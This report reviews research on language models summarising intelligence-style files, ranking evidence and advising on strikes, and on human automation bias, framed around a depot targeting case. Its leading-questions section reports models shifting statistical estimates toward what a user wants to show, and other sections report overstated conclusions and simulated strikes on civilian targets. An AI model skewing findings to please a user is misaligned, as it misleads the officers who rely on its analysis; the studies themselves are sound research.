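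With Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 23% of the original findings reached the next clinician with their certainty intact after both losses (0.50 × 0.456). Summaries are supposed to leave some things out, but failing to preserve the certainty of the findings they keep is harder to defend. When Du and colleagues showed the same model one short passage at a time and asked how certain the finding was, it was right 78% of the time. It could usually recognise doubt, but often failed to carry it over into a summary.

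Summaries may be especially likely to lose doubt expressed in ordinary speech. According to *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summarising transcripts of Japanese videos removed conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. Informants and people on intercepted calls are likely to express doubt conversationally, with phrases like "I think" or "my cousin reckons".

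Models also lose or invent details. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025), a model summarised "more than 200 people" as "a large crowd". Anyone estimating civilian harm would need the number. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports tests of three models that each wrote 600 summaries of clinical trials. Their worst fault was adding claims that reviewers could not trace to the trial record.

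### Evidence that appears only once

The flour distributor's licence is one of 34 items in the file, and none of the others supports it. The closest tests to this case are of how models summarise minority opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The people who wrote the opinions also reported whether they held a minority view. Every model represented minority views less well than other views.

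*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) gives a likely reason: many summarisers treat frequency as a sign of importance. That is reasonable for product reviews but can go badly wrong in a target folder, where five reports may all repeat one informant and a single official document may settle the matter.

For long files, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a popular method in which software summarises parts of the material and then combines the results. An item that appears only once can be lost at either step, so the losses compound.

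Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tried to correct the imbalance by telling five models to count how many texts took each side before summarising them. On a measure of under-representation that started at about 8, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 0.38 when it also reasoned step by step, but a small Llama model's score rose by 0.66 with a plain prompt. Even a perfect count would help little in the depot case, because a proportional summary of 34 items might give the licence half a line.

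### Rankings

Software can use a language model to rank items in three ways. In pointwise ranking, the model scores each item separately and the software sorts the items by score. In pairwise ranking, the model compares two items at a time and the software works out an order from the results. In listwise ranking, the model receives the whole list and returns it in ranked order.

In pointwise ranking, the model scores each item without access to the others, so an item's place in the file cannot affect its score. But the scores tend to bunch. Suppose a model scores 200 leads from 1 to 10, and 45 of them tie for the highest score it gives, an 8. If analysts have time for only 30 leads, something other than the score decides which of the 45 they open, perhaps the time of arrival or the alphabetical order of the place names.

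Pairwise ranking separates close cases better but requires far more comparisons, since 200 leads make 19,900 pairs. A model may also favour whichever item it reads first. Belem and colleagues guarded against this in their own tests by asking the judging model twice, with the order reversed, and treating contradictory answers as a tie. Doing the same for 200 leads would double the number of comparisons to 39,800. The answers can also form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so the software needs a rule for breaking it.

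Listwise ranking needs the least computation but is the most sensitive to the order of the input. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier findings that models answer questions more accurately when the relevant document comes early or late in the input, and that the order of multiple-choice options affects which option they pick. If the same holds for ranking, a model would handle a licence least accurately when it is in the middle of a 34-item file.

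A model can also label the same item differently depending on what else is in the batch. Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognising "probable" and "possible" clinical findings when it was given several findings together than when it was given them one at a time. With several together, it was slightly worse at recognising findings that were undetermined or that a doctor had only proposed to check.

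They also asked the model to order the findings from most to least certain. It got the order right 86% of the time with two findings, but only 48% of the time with five. Longer lists are harder to get entirely right, because five findings form ten pairs and one mistake makes the whole order wrong. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It stayed above 0.72 at every list length, so the model put at least 86% of pairs in the right order.

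If the same rate held for the depot's 34 items, nearly 80 of their 561 pairs would be in the wrong order. Most of these errors would probably be between close neighbours and do no harm. But the vetting officer reads only the top dozen, so if the twelfth and thirteenth items were swapped, she would read the wrong one and not see the other.

The wording of the items and of the request can also change the ranking. If software has the model rewrite reports in a standard format before ranking them by how strongly they point to weapons, and the rewrite changes "may have kept" to "kept", the informant's account will probably rank higher. The licence ranks near the bottom when the model is asked to rank items by relevance to weapons storage, but should rank near the top when the model is asked to rank them by what they reveal about the building's use. The model may have followed both instructions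 correctly.

### Leading questions

Analysts who develop targets often start with something they hope to establish. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether starting this way affects what a language model concludes when it has all the data. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, and built in a known effect. After the mergers, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change in the other three, an average increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period. A simpler but competent analysis of the whole period would find an increase of about 2%.

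Fourteen models analysed the same data on hospital mergers under three requests. The neutral request was to determine the effect of the mergers. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and the third was to show the opposite. Most models answered each request 30 times. The test produced 2,160 responses, including those to a second version of the data about shops instead of hospitals.

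Allen and Peterson measured each model's "intelligence" and "integrity". Intelligence is how close the model's estimates came to the truth under the neutral request. Integrity is how little those estimates fell when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. If a model's estimate for a department drops from 8% to 2%, for example, it has fallen by three-quarters.

The most accurate models shifted their estimates the most towards what the user wanted. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, all among the leading models when the paper came out in February 2026, cut their estimates strongly when the user wanted to show no effect. Requests to show an increase usually raised the estimates. The results for shops were similar. Across the fourteen models, newer ones tended to be more accurate but also more easily swayed by the user's request.

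A high steadiness score can mislead, because a model that always reported no effect would score perfectly, having no reported effect to give up. Another fair objection is that someone who asks a model to show something is asking for advocacy and gets it. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present the results sympathetically without changing the estimates. Their reply is convincing for targeting, because the next reader sees the assessment without the question that prompted it and has no reason to treat it as advocacy.

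The hospital result most closely matches the case of an analyst who asks a model to show that a depot has no civilian use. The answer could understate real signs of civilian use even though the model had all the evidence. But the models in the test ran statistics on a table of numbers, and Allen and Peterson do not claim that the pattern would hold for looser kinds of judgement, such as weighing an informant's word against a licence.

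A question can also be leading even if the user expresses no preference for an answer. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that models dropped important qualifications when users asked which of two approaches looked more promising and why, since the question assumes that one of them must be. An analyst who asks which of six sites is the militia's main weapons store similarly assumes that one of them is, though it may be that none are.

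### Simulated military decisions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what language models choose when they can order strikes themselves. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomacy to attacks. Five actions were strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

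The first two scores are counts of civilian and dual-use strikes per simulation. For the other two, Drinkall gave each of these targets a casualty value, the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks of that kind. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. One score is the average casualty value of the strikes a model chose, and the other is the value of its worst strike in each simulation, averaged across simulations.

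Each model played 30 simulations, with these results:

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. In all three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five.

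Each simulation allows up to 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns. A model picking actions at random would order about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Even LLaMA-3.1 ordered fewer than four, so the models avoided these targets, though far from reliably. An attack on a refugee camp is unlawful however rarely it happens. Dual-use strikes are harder to judge because many can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm.

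Drinkall also tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Region made no clear difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East version as in the South China Sea version. With only ten simulations per model and region, the test could easily miss smaller biases.

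As Drinkall acknowledges, a list in which half the actions are strikes may itself encourage strikes, and there were no human players for comparison. The models also acted as national leaders, which is a very different task from drafting three options for a commander who knows the area. After every turn, software summarised events for all six players, and those summaries may have contributed to the rising casualty values. The design cannot separate their effect from that of the players' own choices.

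A small change to a model's instructions can make it escalate much less in a war game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted an earlier war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored its actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Giving it fifty words of advice from research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

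Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by up to 48%. In Belem and colleagues' rewriting tests, however, models changed the certainty of the text more often at lower temperatures. The models and tasks differed, but a setting that makes a model's plans more cautious evidently does not necessarily make its summaries more faithful.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that escalation is not a fixed property of a model. The results also mean that whoever writes the standing instructions can make the options a commander receives more or less escalatory. The game did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so it cannot show that the calmer advice was better.

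### Newer models and stricter instructions

The models in Drinkall's benchmark and in the tests of tone are well behind those that Maven's users have now. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues tested models much closer to the current ones. They examined seven research systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another looked for exceptions and contrary evidence. A judging model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence.

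Between 23% and 32% of the conclusions from the GPT-5.6 versions were materially overstated, depending on the set of questions. The rate was around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, because a human who checked a sample agreed with 62% of the judge's decisions to mark a conclusion as materially overstated. Even so, recent models clearly still overstate conclusions, and the rate varies widely between systems.

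One reason may be that the systems opened few of the documents they cited. The smaller GPT-5.6 version opened only 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, and both otherwise relied on search results. Exceptions and weaknesses tend to appear deeper in a document. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model sometimes rated a finding as stronger after reading the paper's abstract than after reading its discussion section. A model that works from one-paragraph summaries of intelligence reports could make the same mistake.

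Singha Roy and colleagues then gave two of the systems the full documents and told them to match each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the smaller version of GPT-5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced the share nearly as much. The systems often kept the same central conclusion but added the missing conditions.

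Stricter instructions helped in several of the other tests too, but never removed the problem:

| Test | What it measured | Plain request | Stricter request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, five models rewriting science as news | Sentences whose certainty changed | 64% | 42% |
| Du and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash summaries | Findings kept but stated as plain fact | 38% | 24% |
| Singha Roy and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, with full documents | Conclusions materially overstated | 61% | 25% |
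| Elbaum and Panter, Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 |

In the first row, telling the models to preserve certainty mostly removed their tendency to increase it. They still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences, but they lowered it nearly as often as they raised it. This helps someone who reads a thousand summaries and cares about the average much more than it helps an officer who has to decide about one depot.

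Bigger models bring less consistent gains. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the sentences, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, about the same as its smallest version, but raised certainty less often. In Allen and Peterson's data, the more capable models tended to be swayed more by leading questions.

A classified system may do better or worse than any of these, because it may give the model full reports and carefully tested instructions, or only a few search results and a hurried question. In the research-report test, full documents and better instructions improved Claude Sonnet 5's results about as much as replacing it with GPT-5.6 would have. Knowing which model a headquarters uses is therefore not enough to predict how often its summaries will state possibilities as facts.

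## Experiments on people who receive a machine's recommendation

An overconfident summary does harm only if its reader misses the mistake. Psychologists began studying how people handle faulty machine advice in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the work in aircraft cockpits. In these experiments, and in the military ones that followed, the machine usually gives a short prompt or a one-word identification, much less than a language model produces. The researchers count both commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

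### The cockpit experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared 40 students who had a computer to help them monitor simulated flights with 40 who had only their instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, describes the task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a marked point. The eight short flights included 100 of these events.

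The aid announced events and recommended a response. It did so correctly for 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told users that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid must have caused most of these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 65% of its six wrong instructions although the instruments contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six. The other group has no equivalent figure because it received no instructions.

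The aid still improved the overall result, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. People using it got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 faulty ones. They gained roughly 0.13 correct responses per event when the aid worked and lost 0.52 when it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the benefit would disappear once the aid failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in targeting, one mistaken strike on a flour warehouse could outweigh many correct identifications.

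The students made these errors even though they underestimated how often the aid's instructions were right, putting the figure at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid took responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. She asked 70 students to imagine a flight in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing, and told them how reliable each source was. On average they had no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check. An officer who reads both the summary and the flour distributor's licence might therefore weigh them sensibly, and the greater danger is that she reads only the summary.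 But the students had exact reliability figures, which an officer is unlikely to have for a summary.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators they could check. The pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Military officers may likewise review a machine's recommendations less carefully than they say they do.

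Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts did so as well as beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it. An officer handling several dynamic targets at once works under much the same conditions.

### Identifying aircraft with human or AI advice

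Few of these experiments dealt with military decisions, and most had small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

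In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed more often for an AI than for a human. Since they did not consistently favor machines, a targeting officer may also accept an analyst's mistaken summary about as readily as a language model's.

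Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with some background changed their answers most often after AI advice, at 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The 16% figure is uncertain because very few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both of the questions about AI correctly.

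Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets and the public

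In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The lead author is the former Pentagon official who compared Claude's role in Maven to a chatbot's.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds where it gave one, compared with 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

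The cadets' advantage may be larger than these percentages show, because they include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The public probably had more of these rounds, since their practice accuracy was 52%, compared with 77% for the cadets. If both groups were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, the public gave up a correct answer about 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about 11%.

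The source of the cadets' advantage is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task, and people who can tell the aircraft apart have less reason to defer to a recommendation. Adjusting for practice scores only partly deals with this, because five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

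Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice in the combined sample. This fits poorly with the idea that AI education protected the cadets, but the analysis tested only for a linear relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by it.

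Kahn and colleagues also call the cadets better calibrated because the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public changed about equally often either way. But the advice in the experiment was right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on the descriptions. Outside the laboratory, relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate. It could mislead an officer who trusts a system because it passed an official test, if the software has since switched to a different language model.

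### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 online volunteers. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol marking it as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

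After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants did not learn during the task whether an answer had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answers 58% of the time and the online volunteers 67%. The students' initial answers were right in 72% of trials, but only 54% of their final answers were right when the robot disagreed. The volunteers' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Both groups changed their minds about firing at similar rates.

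The robot's human-like appearance explains little of this. In the second experiment, one version was a plain machine that gave its identifications in a text box during the task. People reversed 65% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 68% and 69% for the two more talkative versions.

Whether reversing an answer is irrational depends on how accurate the participant thinks the robot is. Suppose a student is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that she is right and the robot is wrong is 0.72 × 0.10, or 7.2%, and the chance that the robot is right and she is wrong is 0.28 × 0.90, or 25.2%. When they disagree, her answer has only a 22% chance of being right, so she should change it. If she knows the robot is guessing, she should keep her answer.

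The volunteers rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume it was competent without evidence. Officers may make the same mistake with a new model if they seldom find out whether its earlier summaries were accurate.

When the robot's random advice agreed with participants, they became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In targeting, a worthless second opinion could similarly make an officer more certain of a decision without changing it, and the record of approvals would not show this.

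### Why the rates differ so much

These are the main rates at which people gave way to a machine:

| Participants | Could they check the advice? | How often they gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a cockpit aid (Skitka and colleagues) | Yes, on instruments that were always right | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, from the visible aircraft | 18% of wrong advice |
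| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, from the visible aircraft | 8% of wrong advice |
| Students with a robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | No, only from memory | 58% of random disagreements |
| Online volunteers with a robot (Holbrook and colleagues) | No, only from memory | 67% of random disagreements |

The last two rows count all disagreements, including those where the robot was right, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But the difference between 8% and 67% is far too large for the counting method alone to explain.

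Part of the reason is probably that Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look at the marked images again. Those who reversed their answer had also been less sure of it beforehand, rating their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs.

That does not explain the cockpit result, since those students could check every instruction. But they were busy with the joystick, and the aid was usually right, so checking would mostly have seemed a waste of effort. They also received the instruction before they had made up their own minds, whereas the participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had already committed to an answer and so had something to defend.

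In this respect, the cockpit experiment is closer to targeting. An officer who opens a target folder normally reads somebody else's conclusion first, and may never form a separate view of the site. The cadets rarely abandoned a judgement they had already made (8%), but that figure does not measure how often they would have reached the right judgement if they had seen the AI's recommendation first.

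The experiments also differ in how often the machine was wrong. Half the advice in the aircraft and drone tests was wrong or random, whereas the cockpit aid failed on 12% of events. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An improved language model could therefore make fewer mistakes while its users catch a smaller share of them. Uncaught errors may still become less common overall. If a model's error rate drops from 10% to 2% and reviewers catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%, the share of cases with an uncaught error falls from 4% to 1.6%.

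### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. Parasuraman and Riley earlier wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, which roughly correspond to trusting it too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn note that distrust grows after people see a system fail, even if it is normally very reliable.

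Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

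Distrusting a machine does not necessarily make an officer more cautious about using force. If a language model's output includes a correct warning that a depot has a civilian tenant, an officer who distrusts the model may ignore the warning and approve the strike.

General scepticism leads people to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also to reject more right ones. Suppose an officer reviews 100 machine recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. She accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so on average she rejects 4.5 right ones and accepts 6 wrong ones. After a lecture on the dangers of AI, she accepts only 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. She now accepts 3 wrong recommendations but rejects 18 right ones, so her total errors double from 10.5 to 21. To reduce both kinds of error, she would have to get better at telling right recommendations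 from wrong ones.

Kahn and colleagues predicted that the cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, but thought they might show either more or less automation bias. By their count, however, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about the same share of trials, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate remedies.

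That conclusion is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 1,592 such trials for the public. Yet 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, would have received AI advice only about 1,560 times. The AI should have contradicted them in about half of those cases, since there were two possible answers and whether the advice was right was random. The cadets' total has the same problem.

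The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a participant who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. That would inflate the figures for algorithm aversion in both groups and could explain why the researchers found aversion so much more common than automation bias. Even without this problem, their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, as they acknowledge.

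Some separate evidence suggests that different errors have different causes. In a later cockpit experiment, Skitka found that warning people about both kinds of automation error reduced their commission errors but had no effect on omissions. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests an attitude problem that training or new procedures will fix, when people can miss things for several other reasons.

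### Whether students and cadets can stand in for targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later result from West Point weakens this defence, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as people of similar age and education. An estimate from the public could therefore overstate how often military staff would follow wrong advice.

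The cadets were not targeting officers either. They were under 23 on average, and all were taking an introductory international relations course. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. More experience might help, but the pilots who shut down an engine after a false warning were experienced.

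Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military identification. They designed it to make participants feel uncertain and take the consequences seriously, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Real military staff might be even more reluctant to reverse a "civilian" answer, or they might have grown used to such decisions.

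Time pressure in these experiments lasted for seconds. A targeting cell may work for hours on many cases while commanders wait for results. Tiredness and competing tasks would probably make its members check the machine's recommendations less, but their knowledge of the area and their legal duties would give them more reasons to check. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Targeting also involves several people, but Skitka found that 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. However, the second student in each pair watched the same screen as the first and had multiplication problems to do at the same time. A lawyer and an intelligence analyst who read different documents might catch more errors, provided that their documents do not all derive from the same summary.

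Organisations can cause similar errors even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, a person who follows the procedures will make the same errors as someone who is biased. Experiments on individuals would not detect this organisational cause.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to language models. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces remains limited. A one-word identification gives the reader no reasons, while a language model can supply several paragraphs of them, which may expose a weak argument or make it more convincing. The written analyses in Cheng and colleagues' medical experiment both helped and misled people.

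### Cases that the participant never sees

In all these experiments, people had some access to the evidence itself as well as the machine's advice. The students in the cockpit had their gauges, the cadets could look at the aircraft, and the drone operators saw every marked image, if only briefly. A filter in a targeting system, by contrast, can remove the evidence, or the whole case, before anybody looks at it.

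Skitka and colleagues' test of omission errors comes closest to this situation, because the aid failed to mention something important. But the gauges still showed these events, which is why students without the aid caught 97% of them. Students with the aid missed 41%, all of which they could have caught by looking at the gauges. If a filter drops the depot's licence, the person reading its output gets no alert and has no equivalent of the gauges to check. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice could not change their first answer.

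The researchers also fixed the question and the possible answers in advance. Participants in the aircraft experiment could not answer that the plane was a civilian airliner or ask for another photograph, and the drone operators could only fire or withdraw. This makes errors easy to count, but the experiments do not measure any effect of a system choosing which sites and options to present to a commander.

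A closer test would give two groups of analysts the depot file and remove the licence from one group's copy. Researchers could then compare how many in each group approve the strike and how confident they are, and record whether anyone with the shorter file asks who rents the building.

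## Experiments on wording, order and selection in intelligence assessments

The cadets and pilots in those experiments knew when a machine was advising them, but a summary of the depot file can influence an officer without recommending anything. It may open with the informant's account, give the licence half a line, or call the site a "probable" weapons store, and she may read all of this as neutral background. Psychologists have studied the effects of order, emphasis and wording for decades, sometimes with people who work in intelligence.

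### Heuer on missing, vivid and discredited evidence

The best-known account is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer chose published psychology experiments that seemed relevant to intelligence work and interpreted them for analysts. Some of his claims therefore rest on experiments, and in others he extrapolates from them.

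His evidence is strongest on missing information. His chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* describes an experiment in which researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches included a flat battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with three of the branches removed. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only about half and spread the rest over the causes they could see.

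Non-mechanics did much worse. Heuer thought that analysts would find gaps harder to notice than the mechanics did, because intelligence questions are less orderly than car repairs. His inference is plausible, since a target folder has no branch for "all other documents" to remind the officer that the flour distributor's licence might exist.

Heuer also reports experiments in which false impressions outlasted their evidence. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and researchers told them at random that they were doing well or badly. Participants went on believing this feedback even after the researchers admitted it was meaningless. Heuer suggests, though he calls the idea speculative, that they had already thought of reasons for their success or failure, and the reasons still seemed good. Similarly, an analyst who has worked out why a militia would want a depot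 near the main road may still suspect there is one there after someone corrects the summary.

The evidence on vivid reports is weaker. Heuer's main example is that, twenty years after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer, doctors smoked less the closer their specialty was to the lungs. He attributes this to what they saw at work, but doctors chose their specialties, and those who chose lungs may have differed from the start. He also says that analysts probably give too little weight to statistics, but he presents this as a guess.

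He thought it likely, though he cites no experiment, that a warning about a doubtful source does not reduce a report's effect on the analyst at all. If he is right, a language model summary that drops the warning does less damage than it seems to, because analysts would have ignored the warning anyway.

According to Heuer, analysts tend either to reject an uncertain report completely or to treat it as certain. Suppose an informant reports that a militia brought rocket motors to a depot. The report is 75% likely to be right, and if it is, there is a 75% chance that the motors are still there. An analyst who treats the report as certain puts the chance of finding motors at 75%. The correct figure is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, assuming there would be no motors if the informant was wrong.

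### Gains and losses

Most participants in Heuer's experiments were not intelligence staff. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2014) tested framing effects on intelligence agents. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, the researchers recruited 36 agents from a US federal intelligence agency and compared them with college students and older adults who had finished college. The agents had served for an average of seven years.

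Each participant made 30 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. The Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments* gives an example in which a disease threatens a town of 600 people:

| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does |
| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do |

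The two versions describe the same options, and the average number of survivors is 200 in both. Someone with consistent preferences would choose the same option in both versions, but many people take the certain option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. The agents showed this inconsistency more strongly than the students and were more confident in their choices. The older adults were about as biased as the students, sometimes more so, but less biased than the agents.

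Reyna had predicted this from her theory that part of gaining experience is learning to rely on the gist of a problem instead of the exact numbers. The gist of the gain version is a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favours the certain option. The gist of the loss version is a choice between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. When the researchers changed the task to test this explanation, the students looked as biased as the agents.

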